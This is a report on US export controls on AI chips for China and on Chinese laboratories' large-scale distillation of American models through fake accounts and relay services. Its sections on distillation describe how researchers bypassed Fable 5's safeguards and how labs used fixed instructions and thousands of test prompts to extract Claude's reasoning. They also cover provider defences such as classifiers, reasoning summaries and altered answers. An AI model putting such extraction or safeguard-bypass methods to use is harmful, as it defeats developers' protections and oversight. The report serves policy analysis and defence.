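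Later deals were larger and arranged for specific customers. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million. At Epoch's conversion rate, those chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. Before the purchase, the seller had found a Chinese customer, a start-up called INF Tech. Indosat kept the chips, and American rules at the time allowed the arrangement.

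Chinese companies' offshore training increased steadily after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* names ByteDance and Alibaba as the most visible examples. The timing fits the second prediction, that closing one route moves business to another. But Chinese companies' demand for computing was growing anyway, and nobody has measured how much of the increase came from customers who would otherwise have bought H20s.

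Nvidia defended the practice in a statement quoted by Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, saying that the rules allowed clouds outside controlled countries "by design". That was a fair reading of the rules, and it was also good for Nvidia's sales.

Renting was also far cheaper than buying from a smuggler. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so an eight-chip server cost about $504,000 a year to rent. The highest asking price for a B300 server in Shenzhen, $3.4 million, would cover more than six years of rent. The comparison leaves out electricity, which the rent normally covers, and resale value, which a buyer keeps. Still, few companies had a financial reason to pay Shenzhen prices if they could send their data abroad and find a provider with chips available.

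By 2026 rented machines provided about 23% of China's computing power, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Two thirds of that rental demand went to Southeast Asia. In the summer, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had obtained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice.

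### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new BIS rule has two main parts, which news reports often treat as one. The first applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and the second to chip shipments to five countries.

Under the first part, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is roughly 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. About 300 B200s, or 38 eight-chip servers, reach the same total. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

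The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Several clauses address known ways around the earlier rules, and most leave some room for new ones.

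| Clause | Evasion it addresses | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power for Chinese customers | Renting chips that the customer may not buy | Rentals below the limit, or inside the United States |
| Ultimate-parent test | Renting through a foreign subsidiary | A change of parent or headquarters |
| Adding up linked data centres | Splitting one large rental between connected sites | Rentals at sites with no connection |
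| "Direct or indirect" access | Renting through an intermediary | Long chains of resellers |
| Licence for a later change of use | Buying chips for local customers, then renting them to Chinese ones | Changes that nobody reports |
| Licence for five countries | Front companies that order chips and send them on | Front companies in other countries |
| Exemption for recommendation systems | None; it spares online shops and social media | Chips declared for recommendations and used for other work |

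Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and how sites are added together as key subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

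Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. It then has 7,000 chips without any site crossing the limit. The company could use them to run finished models for customers and for thousands of small experiments. It could not easily train one large model on them, because chips in different places would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. If it installed connections fast enough to avoid these delays, the sites would probably count as linked. The rule therefore limits large training runs more than it limits the use of models.

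A customer that stays below the limit can still do useful work if it can wait. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which would be about five months on 760 of those chips. But V3 dates from 2024, and the largest models are now several times its size, so the limit is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to compete with them.

The change-of-use clause goes further than most customs rules. If a Malaysian company buys servers for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory above the limit, it needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. The Bureau of Industry and Security says data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Threatening future supplies is sensible because American courts may not be able to reach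 an operator, but almost every operator will want newer chips.

BIS also disallowed the usual *de minimis* exception for these chips, which exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content from US export controls. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server therefore does not remove the need for a licence.

Intermediaries are harder to deal with. A Thai industry source said in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) that a customer who rents chips in Thailand could pass the capacity on to a user in a restricted country, so operators would have to find out who owns their customers and who ultimately uses the chips. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. Under US export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, but a convincing middleman with a lawful business may still satisfy an honest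 seller.

Chinese companies can probably still rent chips inside the United States, as ByteDance reportedly sought to do, because the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. American officials can at least inspect the data centres there.

The list of five countries gives smugglers a reason to move to countries that are not on it. C4ADS found restricted chips being shipped through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and the last two are not on the list. The commerce secretary can add countries, but the washing-machine and solar cases suggest that traders will often have moved before an addition takes effect. Server shipments to Vietnam and India over the next year will be a good test of the second prediction.

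BIS also tightened its rules for factories that make or package advanced chips for outside designers. It presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory shows otherwise, and designers in countries subject to licence requirements now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Without these rules, a Chinese company could have a powerful chip made abroad under the name of a front company.

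### Ownership tests

The ultimate-parent test addresses the simplest use of a shell company, registering a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Registration takes little time or money, and under the earlier remote-access policy a Chinese company would not have needed a subsidiary at all. Now a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese because Alibaba does. Operators must also examine any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

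A company can still change its parent. Founders might move the headquarters to Singapore, or Chinese investors might sell enough shares that the company no longer has a Chinese parent. Such moves can be genuine. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 while it was trying to grow abroad. As with factories that move to avoid a duty, officials will have to distinguish real relocation from a change of address. Replacing a parent is also harder than replacing a shell company because it involves investors, tax and often the Chinese government's approval, so this gap is probably narrower than the gap for unlinked sites.

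BIS has another ownership rule, based on blacklists instead of headquarters. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for American goods. Until 2025 the restriction did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. In September 2025 BIS extended the restriction to any company that listed firms own by half or more, separately or together. The change addressed the problem of name lists going out of date, because a new subsidiary would be restricted from its first day.

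The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Federal Register notice set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Garcia Herrero gives 10 January as the end of the current truce, so BIS may have extended the suspension to match.

Suspending the half-ownership rule has a limited effect on advanced AI chips, because the ultimate-parent test already covers most subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule would add joint ventures in which, for example, two listed firms each hold 25% and neither is the parent. It would also cover ordinary American goods that have no headquarters test. A listed firm could avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49%, but the rule was in force for only six weeks, which was too short to learn how many firms would do so.

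### Early evidence

Buyers and sellers began to respond before the rule existed. On 6 November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Six days later, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. The report rests on three unnamed people, as Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes, but the behaviour is what one would expect and resembles the stockpiling of 2022.

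The rush may have achieved little. The first part of the rule applies worldwide, so if Moonshot's business exceeds the limit, a European data centre needs a licence for it just as a Thai one does. Existing contracts get only the 90 days.

Nvidia also acted before the rules changed. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. A partner with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers. The rule that followed allows about 760 without a licence.

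The rental price of a B300 fell by 7% soon afterwards, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index by Liquid Compute, a New York company that is building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that data centres in Asia that had served Chinese customers had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, notes that the price had been $4.55 a year earlier and that new B300 orders still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there was no general glut.

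If the rule is working, rents should fall outside China as Chinese tenants leave, and prices should rise inside it. Both have happened. But Shenzhen prices had already risen steeply before the rule. Downing gave a price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack on 9 November, compared with the later $3.4 million for a server, though the two figures may not describe the same machine. The rental price comes from a single index that covers less than a month, published by a company that hopes to profit from reselling spare capacity. Nvidia's quota may also explain part of the fall in rents.

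The most direct evidence about AI development comes from people at Chinese laboratories. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, another leading laboratory, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the restrictions could push it into 2027.

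These forecasts come from unnamed people. The Moonshot forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and small rentals need no licence. American companies' improved defences against distillation also contributed to Z.ai's delay. If the Moonshot forecast is roughly right, though, rented chips were a large part of what Moonshot trained on, and smuggled or Chinese-made chips could not quickly replace them.

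### Objections from industry and the five countries

Malaysia has the most to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and for up to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The figure is uncertain because operators do not name their tenants. The Chinese share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

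The Malaysian government still complied quickly. It told 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the rule, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the government advised operators not to host or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed. If the fourth prediction is right, other companies could easily replace those seven. But the speed of the response suggests that Washington's other threat had some effect. BIS warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tougher licence rules. The countries that chips pass through otherwise lack a reason to enforce a foreign rule, and a threat to their own trade gives them one.

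Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the ministries were also asking American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Honest Singapore cloud companies have a reasonable complaint, because they now need a licence for chips that Amazon or Microsoft can install nearby without one.

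The Thai industry source made the same objection and expected higher costs, delayed projects and emptier data centres. Some customers will probably also move to the American companies. Officials who want to trace chips may not mind, since a few large American firms with much to lose are easier to supervise than hundreds of small operators. The fifth prediction rests on this reasoning, but the shift would also give American companies a commercial advantage, which foreign governments are unlikely to overlook.

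Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) criticizes BIS for not explaining why it chose each of the five countries and not defining what success would look like. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that BIS used a procedure that let the rule take effect before the public could comment. A long consultation would have given buyers time to stockpile, but without one, nobody outside government tested the choice of countries or the 12,000,000 limit beforehand.

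The rule was also unusual in that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, links the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and notes that it came out as President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. A rule written partly under political pressure may not last if the pressure changes, and the H20 reversals give companies some reason to wait. But members of Congress were pushing for further export controls in the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*), and a law would be harder to reverse.

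Garcia Herrero lists figures that could show the rule's effect, including rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licences for Chinese tenants and cancelled leases. The licence figures may be the most useful. If BIS approves most applications from data centres with Chinese customers, the rule will mainly give officials a record of who rents what, which would still be more than they had before.

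## What AI companies and security agencies recorded

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips can still pay for answers from an American model and train its own model on them. The provider's logs record the account, the network address, the payment method and the text of every request. In 2026 Anthropic reported three times on what it found in its logs, and in September three American security agencies issued an advisory on the same subject.

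### Contract terms and one government order

Most access restrictions are contract terms. Anthropic bars use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). A customer who breaks the terms can lose the account or face a lawsuit, though a lawsuit is of little use against someone who signed up under a false name. Users who pay with stolen cards also commit fraud, the charge that Singapore brought in its server case, but someone has to identify them before they can be charged.

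US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026). BIS issued opinions that renting chips remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that these opinions also cover the remote use of software. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS has no such authority now.

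The export rules also briefly had a category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the category, 4E091, in January 2025 for advanced models whose makers keep the weights private, and JD Supra gives its threshold as 10^26 training operations. The government never enforced the category and, as Morrison Foerster explains, removed it in the rule of 19 November 2026.

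The immediate effect was small, because 4E091 covered sending a copy of a model abroad and did not stop foreign customers from querying a model in the United States. But developers lost the only published test they could use to determine in advance whether the export rules applied to their model. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026.

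On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. These are the only models Washington is known to have restricted by order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general release, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws.

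Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement. On 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, the government lifted the controls on both models.

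Mayer Brown considers the order legally novel. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet applied the requirement to foreign nationals everywhere. It also treated access to a model as an export, contrary to its own opinions. The November rule on chip rentals avoids this second problem because it applies the licence requirement to chips, which are shipped or transferred abroad. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

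Otherwise the US government relies on cooperation. It set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework and that American open-weight models, which anyone can download, are reportedly exempt. Foreign customers therefore have no published rule on which future models they may use.

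### Selling to Chinese-owned companies

The providers' policies differ most over the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google serve subsidiaries such as the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, while Anthropic does not. Constantin writes that these sales unsettled Washington precisely because they are legal. Combs (2026), in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*, reports that Google defended its position by citing its safeguards.

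Both policies have a reasonable case. A subsidiary that buys openly gives its real name and bank account, and the provider can monitor what it does. If the provider refuses to sell to it, the subsidiary can buy through a reseller and hide its use among thousands of false accounts. But a provider cannot see whether staff in Singapore pass the model's answers on to colleagues in China.

OpenAI's openness did not prevent the suspected distillation that led it to cut off Alibaba-linked users in June. Anthropic refused to sell to Alibaba at all, yet by its own count it received far more requests from Alibaba than from any other laboratory. Without a comparable count from OpenAI, nobody can say which policy let more requests through.

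### What the logs showed

Companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic objects to outsiders covertly distilling Claude, its family of models, on an industrial scale. Claude's reasoning is especially valuable to them because a student model can learn a method from the steps that lead to an answer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's response, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. According to Euronext (2026), Anthropic wrote to two senators on 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published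 in September, covers seven companies.

| Company | February account | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
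| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | No period given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | No period given |

The totals are a poor guide to intensity because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averages more than 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot.

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter dated from May or later, more than 120 million of the 151 million came after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic. Both explanations suggest that enforcement had been weak up to that point.

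According to Anthropic, the companies used Claude in different ways. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to its requests, and trained three versions of its Qwen model on the results. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and showed them Claude's answers, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to some people who used its models through coding tools. Both companies saved such exchanges for training.

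The customers presumably did not know that an American company was receiving their data. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of an individual. Another was working with data from an agency of Russia's Ministry of Defence. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions and replayed them through Claude, apparently to improve training data rather than to answer the customers.

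SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Checks on new accounts can't stop this, and closing an account doesn't recover transcripts that someone has already sold.

MiniMax allegedly created a shell company to run a transfer station. In the duty and chip cases, the shell company usually posed as the buyer or importer, whereas this one sold access to others and, Anthropic believes, kept copies of the traffic. Anthropic notes that the service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. This suggests a link to MiniMax, though a reseller might also offer only what its customers cannot get elsewhere. Direct evidence connecting the company to MiniMax would be stronger, but Anthropic did not publish any.

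### How investigators linked accounts to companies

Anthropic attributed the activity in two steps, and first had to show that many accounts belonged to one operation. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on it do not look like ordinary customers. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

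To identify who was behind the operation, Anthropic used network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same users. Some request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also found that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's public product plans.

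This second step is more prone to error, because different customers share the same relays. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account or address alone is not enough to identify a laboratory. Data that names an employee is much stronger evidence, though that employee might have been using Claude for a personal project.

Other companies' observations provide some corroboration. In February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output, according to Just Security. In September the National Security Agency, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot,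 Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they call distillation the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

The advisory from three security agencies is stronger evidence than one company's account, and it describes the distillation of OpenAI, Google and xAI models as well as Claude. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so part of the advisory may repeat what the providers reported.

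The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed in September. Both came out after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could have used them to train updated versions of R1 and V3, but not the original R1, which came out in early 2025.

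A second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, a failed attempt by Zhipu. Moonshot might have bought Fable's answers from resellers or used traffic that Anthropic had not traced to it. It would also have had to work fast, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only three days in June and then from 1 July, and K3 was out by August.

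### What the providers did about it

Anthropic began by tightening verification in February for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had most often exploited to open false accounts. By September its systems could also require identification from users who showed signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed the check. These checks confirm who holds an account but not who sends the requests, so a transfer station can get past them if it finds people willing to register in their own names.

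Behaviour classifiers, programs that flag suspicious patterns of use, can catch relays that have passed the identity check, but they also flag innocent users. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,750 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged customers are honest. Asking all flagged customers for identification is more proportionate than banning them.

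The evidence suggests that bans interrupt access only briefly. Anthropic acknowledged in February that a new account replaces each one it bans, and that a single relay network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. When it later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In May it banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, some of them for work on dangerous viruses, and helped take down its relays, but the operator was back within days. This is what the fourth prediction implies for names that cost little to replace, and replacement was much faster than in the customs cases.

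Anthropic now tries to trace a group of accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. How long a fraudulent account survives and how many answers it collects would be useful measures of progress. Rough averages from the published figures show no trend, at 670 exchanges per account in the February cases, about 270 for Xiaomi and at least 2,800 for Zhipu, which ran part of its campaign through only 273 accounts.

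Protections built into a model have a better record. Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards degraded the attempt until Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's best model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The banned research platform likewise used a competitor's more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would refuse. The second prediction, that evasion moves when one route closes, therefore applies between providers as well as between countries. But the switch left Zhipu worse off, since an older model's outputs are less useful for training.

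Another laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An attacker needs only one technique that works, and a filter that stopped 99% of 12,000 would still let 120 through.

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose that reasoning. These measures apply to honest and dishonest customers alike, so they work even when Anthropic has not identified the distiller. They also give honest developers less flexibility, and some of those developers would like to see the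 full reasoning.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A laboratory that doesn't notice may spend months training on flawed data, and the possibility of altered answers may make laboratories distrust everything they collect. But the agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of responses to detect such countermeasures. Mistakes would also be worse than with a ban, because an honest customer who receives slightly wrong answers may never know to complain. The method therefore seems safest when several independent signals point to the same operation.

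The agencies' third recommendation is that model providers, cloud companies and resellers compare the activity they see. Relays spread their traffic across many services so that no single provider sees the whole pattern. Sharing information about Zhipu, for example, could help the laboratory whose model Zhipu turned to after Fable. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities since at least February. No published figures show how many accounts other companies closed as a result.

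### Replies and objections

The accused companies have said little in response. None of the three companies named in Anthropic's first accusations, in February, had replied publicly or to the press when TechInformed published its article. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment about the June letter. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a company may stay quiet on its lawyers' advice or because it sees no benefit in arguing with a competitor.

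Outsiders cannot check the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a Washington policy group that favours stronger action against distillation, describes them as allegations from providers that nobody has independently verified. In June Anthropic counted almost 25,000 Alibaba accounts. In September it described two main pools but gave a size only for the first, nearly 5,000, so readers cannot reconcile the figures.

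In the customs cases, an accused importer could submit documents, and a company like Deacero could appeal to a court. In the AI case, Anthropic holds all the records behind its accusation and also decides the penalty. Publishing the logs would expose customers' data and help evaders, but an independent auditor could examine a random sample of the flagged accounts and report how many belonged to the company Anthropic named.

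Providers also have a commercial interest in the accusations. Osmonbekov connects the Alibaba dispute with questions about Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and whether a leading AI company can defend its advantage over cheaper imitators. Anthropic also supports chip export controls, and it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more home-grown than it is. If so, a common argument against the controls is weaker. But the accusation against Alibaba was also embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to admit that tens of thousands of fake accounts had passed its checks and that rivals could copy some of its work. Neither admission would please investors. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its interpretation of the traffic than to doubt that the traffic existed.

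Fortune (2026) asked where a distillation attack ends and standard industry practice begins. Laboratories routinely distil their own models, so the technique itself cannot be the offence. SCSP bases the distinction on authorisation, meaning whether a company used deception or got around access controls to copy a competitor's capabilities. That test is clear for a laboratory that uses stolen payment cards, but less clear for one that buys transcripts from a vendor without asking how the vendor obtained them.

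The most important objection is that the number of exchanges does not measure what the companies gained. Anthropic's totals include requests from Moonshot's customers, ordinary programming help and grading of other models' answers. About 770,000 of Zhipu's more than 3 million exchanges in ten days passed through its pipeline for cleaning up Claude's extracted reasoning. A small set of well-chosen answers may also be more useful than a large, repetitive one. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has not published how large the improvements were.

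SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. It charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The gap was smallest before the huge campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026, although it narrowed again while they were under way.

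Better evidence would come from what happens to a laboratory when it can no longer collect answers. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 cannot show how much distillation was worth, because the new limits on chip rentals also contributed. But the delay is a rare sign of the countermeasures' effect that does not come from the companies that designed them.

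## What outside researchers measured in the market for resold model access

The transfer stations in Anthropic's logs also sell to the general public, so outsiders can study them without relying on providers' help or accusations. Researchers have bought access and tested it, scanned the internet for relay servers, compared prices and traced payments. But much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against fraud and cybercrime, and they benefit if the problem looks large.

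### Account suppliers, pools, relays and buyers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a post for the security company Vectoral, divides the market into four layers.

- Account suppliers sell accounts that they have registered in bulk, and payment cards that pass American and European billing checks.
- Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and move traffic to another one when a provider closes the first.
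- Relays sell the pool's capacity to the public through a Chinese-language website, with billing and customer support.
- Buyers are mostly developers and small companies looking for cheap access, along with some laboratories that want to distill the models.

Many operators run both a pool and a relay, and some buyers resell what they buy. Other participants specialize in identity checks. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, drawing on a ChinaTalk report, describes agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit people to pass the checks in person.

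Most of this evidence rests on what people in the trade say. Willison (2026) notes that Lenhard's main source was one thread on a Chinese forum, where operators have some reason to boast. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of the ChinaTalk report, cautions that the report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

Like a shell exporter, an account supplier provides a name that will pass a check. Chinese makers of plastic bags sold through one other company to get its lower EU duty rate, whereas the operator of an account pool uses hundreds of names and expects to lose some every week. The relay is closer to an entrepôt trader, a merchant in a hub such as Hong Kong who imports goods in order to re-export them. Some Hong Kong traders sold ways to evade Chinese tariffs alongside legitimate services. Relays also run the same software that ordinary companies use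 to manage their own accounts.

### Relay servers and payments

Team Cymru, a security company, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000. In September 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reported the later count, and *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) rounded the earlier one to 10,000. The published details describe the first 10,867 servers. A longer search finds more servers, so the increase does not mean that the market grew sevenfold.

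The server count may also overstate the number of businesses, since one operator may run many servers and the count may include relays that a few colleagues share. But the scan probably missed many relays. Nearly all those it found ran one of two programs by the same developer, whereas Lenhard reports that almost every relay he examined ran one of two other programs. Either the two searches covered different parts of the market, or they looked at different layers of it, since a pool and the relay that sells its capacity can use different software.

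Chip smuggling and duty evasion both pass through a few hubs, especially Malaysia, but relays are widely spread. Team Cymru found them on 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11% of the total. Pitt attributed hubs to a large lawful trade that hides the unlawful one, and ordinary web traffic can hide relays in the same way almost everywhere. A rule like the November 2026 chip rule, which names five countries, would therefore do little against relays.

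The software is much more concentrated, with 87% of the first 10,867 relays running the same program. But its code is public, and other developers have copied the project more than 8,000 times, so removing the original would not remove the copies. Of the 26 commercial sponsors listed on the project's page, 15 sell access through relays and seven sell residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from households.

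Team Cymru also observed more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to a cluster of 304 relays in the United States over eight days in late August. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. According to Markovic, this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers could not see the requests. Ordinary programming would also produce a high ratio, because coding tools send long files and the earlier conversation with each request and often get short answers. Distillers want long answers, so the ratio is, if anything, slight evidence against distillation.

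Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). It found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. The services also took ordinary money, including through WeChat and Alipay. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models.

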